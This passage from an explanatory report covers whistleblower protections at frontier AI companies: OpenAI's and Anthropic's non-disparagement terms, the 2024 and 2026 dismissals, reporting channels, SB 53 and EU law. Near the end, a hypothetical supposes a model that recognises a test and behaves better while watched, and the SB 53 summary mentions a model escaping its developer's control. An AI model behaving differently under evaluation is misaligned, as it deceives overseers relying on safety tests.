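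On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. They still had to protect confidential information. OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but the threat of losing them may still have discouraged people from criticising the company.

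### Anthropic's terms and the complaint to the SEC

Anthropic had used similar clauses more narrowly. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to shares employees had already earned.

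McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI backed down. He said people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised a safety concern. He regretted that some old agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

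An Anthropic employee who refused to sign the agreement therefore risked much less than Kokotajlo did. But anyone who believed it was secret would have kept quiet about it, so outsiders could misread employees' silence at both companies.

Both companies later answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute about contract terms that might deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Anthropic said it had none. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, but not reports inside the company or to a regulator. It also said it now used non-disparagement clauses only in particular cases where both sides had agreed to one.

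Contracts can also keep information from the government. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC rewards for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar reports to regulators, and it published its reporting policy a few months later. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding.

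That month several senators also wrote to OpenAI. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked, among other things, whether the company followed its own supplier code, which requires suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and a channel for whistleblowers.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He gave his version two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the details in *OpenAI #8* but qualified them with "at least according to Leopold".

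Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that colleagues often did this and that he had checked the document for sensitive material.

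An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns about security and that they had not led to his dismissal. She also disputed his description of its security. William Saunders's later Senate testimony about weak access controls supports Aschenbrenner's warning but doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

Both accounts could be partly true. He had sent a document outside the company, and a manager who found him irritating may have judged this more harshly than if a colleague had done it. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI treated other researchers who shared drafts with outsiders, which the company hasn't published.

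### The dismissals of October 2026

More than two years later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

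OpenAI's own statement that day was vaguer. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also mentioned a pattern of misconduct but did not name an outside organisation.

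The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts on X. The table gives their side, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
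|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
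| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on keeping models open to monitoring | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |

The three also denied leaking a story that The Information published in September about whether OpenAI's newest model would be harder to monitor. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

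OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader praised their contributions and agreed with their recommendations.

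OpenAI has not said publicly which policies they broke, what information was involved or who received it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave no direct answer when TechCrunch asked about the policies and about how it protects staff who raise concerns. An employer may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but privacy can't explain why, as Korbak said, OpenAI put nothing in writing even for him.

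The three wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, whether Korbak broke a rule may depend on what the rule was when he sent each message. METR, which depends on OpenAI for access, received his messages and could help settle this, but it declined to comment to NPR.

The three dismissed employees stood out from their colleagues more for their close contact with outsiders than for their opinions. All three had posted in September about safety or pacing AI development, which might suggest a motive for the dismissals, but hundreds of their colleagues had signed the July letter on pacing, which OpenAI endorsed. Close contact with outsiders is also what one would expect if OpenAI's version is correct.

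They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI let assessors from METR and three other organisations into the company in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking freely, which is harder to check from outside. As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or published a fuller account.

### Reporting a concern inside the company

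In April 2024 OpenAI opened an Integrity Line, which employees can use at any hour without giving their names. When the signatories of "A Right to Warn" asked for an anonymous channel two months later, the company pointed to this hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the signatories had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and announced a revised version on 12 January 2026. Employees can take concerns to their manager, human resources, the compliance or legal teams, or the Integrity Line, and the policy forbids retaliation (OpenAI, 2026). Employees may also report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's office, but they may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects.

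The announcement didn't explain what had changed. Judging by the date, one reason may be a California law with new requirements for such channels, which had come into force on 1 January.

Transformer criticised the earlier version for being general and offering few specific guarantees. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and dismissed employees may lose large future payments. Reports also go through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if the complaint proved true. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its investigators can act independently, even when a report concerns senior managers, and can hire outside experts without approval.

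In their answers to the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their policies covered safety concerns that might not break any rule, as well as pressure to compromise on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also covered misleading statements to regulators or the public, an option OpenAI did not select. Google DeepMind promised an answer within 90 days and let people take a concern to a regulator if it missed the deadline, while OpenAI had no deadlines. These are the companies' own descriptions, given before Anthropic published its policy or OpenAI revised its own.

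OpenAI also said it protects employees who take a concern outside the company under every condition the institute listed. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI's note mentioned only government agencies. An employee who relied on the short answer and called a newspaper could have no protection.

The whistleblower group AIWI rates six companies on how much they publish about their reporting systems. It credits only OpenAI with publishing a reporting policy, and gives no credit to the other five, which include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google counts its public code of conduct as such a policy, but AIWI wants details such as deadlines, appeals and who investigates. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, so Anthropic's rating may be out of date.

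The rating covers openness, so AIWI warns that a company could score well with a bad policy. No company has reached the rating's next level, which requires figures on how many people reported something, what happened to their reports and how those people fared afterwards. In a Dutch study AIWI cites, 54 per cent of 70 companies published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

A study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, also cited by AIWI, found that firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines. Companies where people report freely may catch problems early, so high figures need not reflect badly on a company, though it might fear they would. If a frontier AI company received no reports in a year, either it would have very few problems or its staff would be too nervous to report them.

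The way a company runs its reporting channel can discourage people from using it. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took training on how to report a concern. Transformer reports that another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

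### The law in force

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of the most serious AI incidents. Their employer may not punish them for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
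- The company has broken the act itself, for instance by failing to follow its own published safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

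The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 is still narrower than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer notes that the earlier bill defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for the information they could disclose.

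In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report to the company or directly to an authority. They can also go public if nobody acts on the report in time, or if they have good reason to think the danger is imminent. A contract can't take these rights away, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason.

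The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Late that year, Transformer wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it since. If it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

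Older laws protect employees of listed American companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. An employee who thinks the company has misled investors about its safeguards might be able to report that as a securities matter, but one who simply thinks the safeguards are too weak can't.

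### A concern that breaks no law

Suppose the two answers the tester got past the filter would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and her managers still launch the model on time. The company promised only that its safeguards would have "sufficiently reduced" the risk. No law sets how many days or failures are allowed, so the launch probably breaks no rule, at least in California.

| Who raises it | With whom | Would the law probably protect them? |
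|---|---|---|
| The tester, in San Francisco | Her manager or the Attorney General | Yes, under SB 53, if a court finds the danger specific and substantial |
| The tester, in San Francisco | A journalist, or an evaluator such as METR | Not under SB 53 |
| A product engineer in San Francisco who saw the results | The Attorney General | Not under SB 53, because managing such risks isn't part of his job |
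| A contractor hired to run the tests | The Attorney General | Not under SB 53, which covers employees |
| A tester in Dublin | The company or a European authority | Yes, if she reasonably believes the launch breaches the AI Act |
| A tester in London | Her employer | Possibly, because British law covers likely dangers to health and safety even when nobody has broken a rule |

The Dublin tester may be better off because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing a model with a known flaw in its safeguards could breach that duty, even if the launch was lawful in California.

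Suppose instead that the filter blocked all 100 attempts, but the tester suspects that the model recognised the test and behaved better as a result. She thinks eight days was too short to find out. She can point only to a lack of evidence that the model is safe, not to a specific danger, and SB 53 would probably not protect her. But David Robinson and several other former employees say a similar problem worries them most.

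She would have more protection if the company's framework had promised three weeks of testing, because cutting the tests to eight days would then violate the framework and reporting that would be protected. A company that writes "as appropriate" instead of "three weeks" makes its promise harder to break but also, perhaps unintentionally, leaves its staff less protected. Many of the phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks have this effect.

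Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that existing laws protecting disclosures about public health might cover certain catastrophes but less clearly cover newer risks, such as AI systems that are very good at persuading people. Lawmakers could protect any safety concern held in good faith, but companies would worry about employees releasing trade secrets whenever they disagreed with a decision. A compromise would be to protect almost any concern reported to a regulator that can keep information confidential, and fewer concerns reported to the press.

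If Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 would probably have helped him little, because METR isn't one of the recipients the act lists. Balesni's contacts with executives and board members come closer to a protected report, but they would have qualified only if he was warning them about a danger or violation the act covers.

### Did more people speak out afterwards?

Former OpenAI staff spoke more often after the company released them in May 2024. "A Right to Warn" appeared twelve days later, and Saunders testified to the Senate that September. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler published their reasons for leaving, and twelve former employees tried to support Musk's lawsuit. Goldman reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that others signed a public letter asking California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's restructuring.

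A count of critics before and after that date can't show that the contracts caused any difference, because OpenAI was also growing fast. To use invented figures, if three of 300 former employees criticised the company in the year before the change and twelve of 1,200 did so in a later year, the number of critics would have quadrupled while the share stayed at 1 per cent. The real figures would be hard to get, since OpenAI doesn't publish how many people have left or how many signed the old agreement.

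Much else changed at the same time. The models became more dangerous, former staff could testify in a lawsuit and at a Senate hearing, and reporters became more eager to hear from them. Some had sold shares and had enough money to risk making enemies. Public criticism by former staff may also have led OpenAI to relax its contracts, rather than the reverse, since it did so only after Kokotajlo and others had begun to talk.

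People who left well before May 2024 would give better evidence. Some had signed the agreement and some, like Kokotajlo, had not. If those who had signed suddenly became more outspoken in the weeks after they were released from it, and the others did not, the clause had probably been keeping them quiet. A researcher would need to know who had signed. The agreement was designed to conceal this, but former employees are now free to say.

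Some reasons for silence remained after OpenAI relaxed its contracts. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" withheld their names, although the company had already told former staff that they were free to criticise it.
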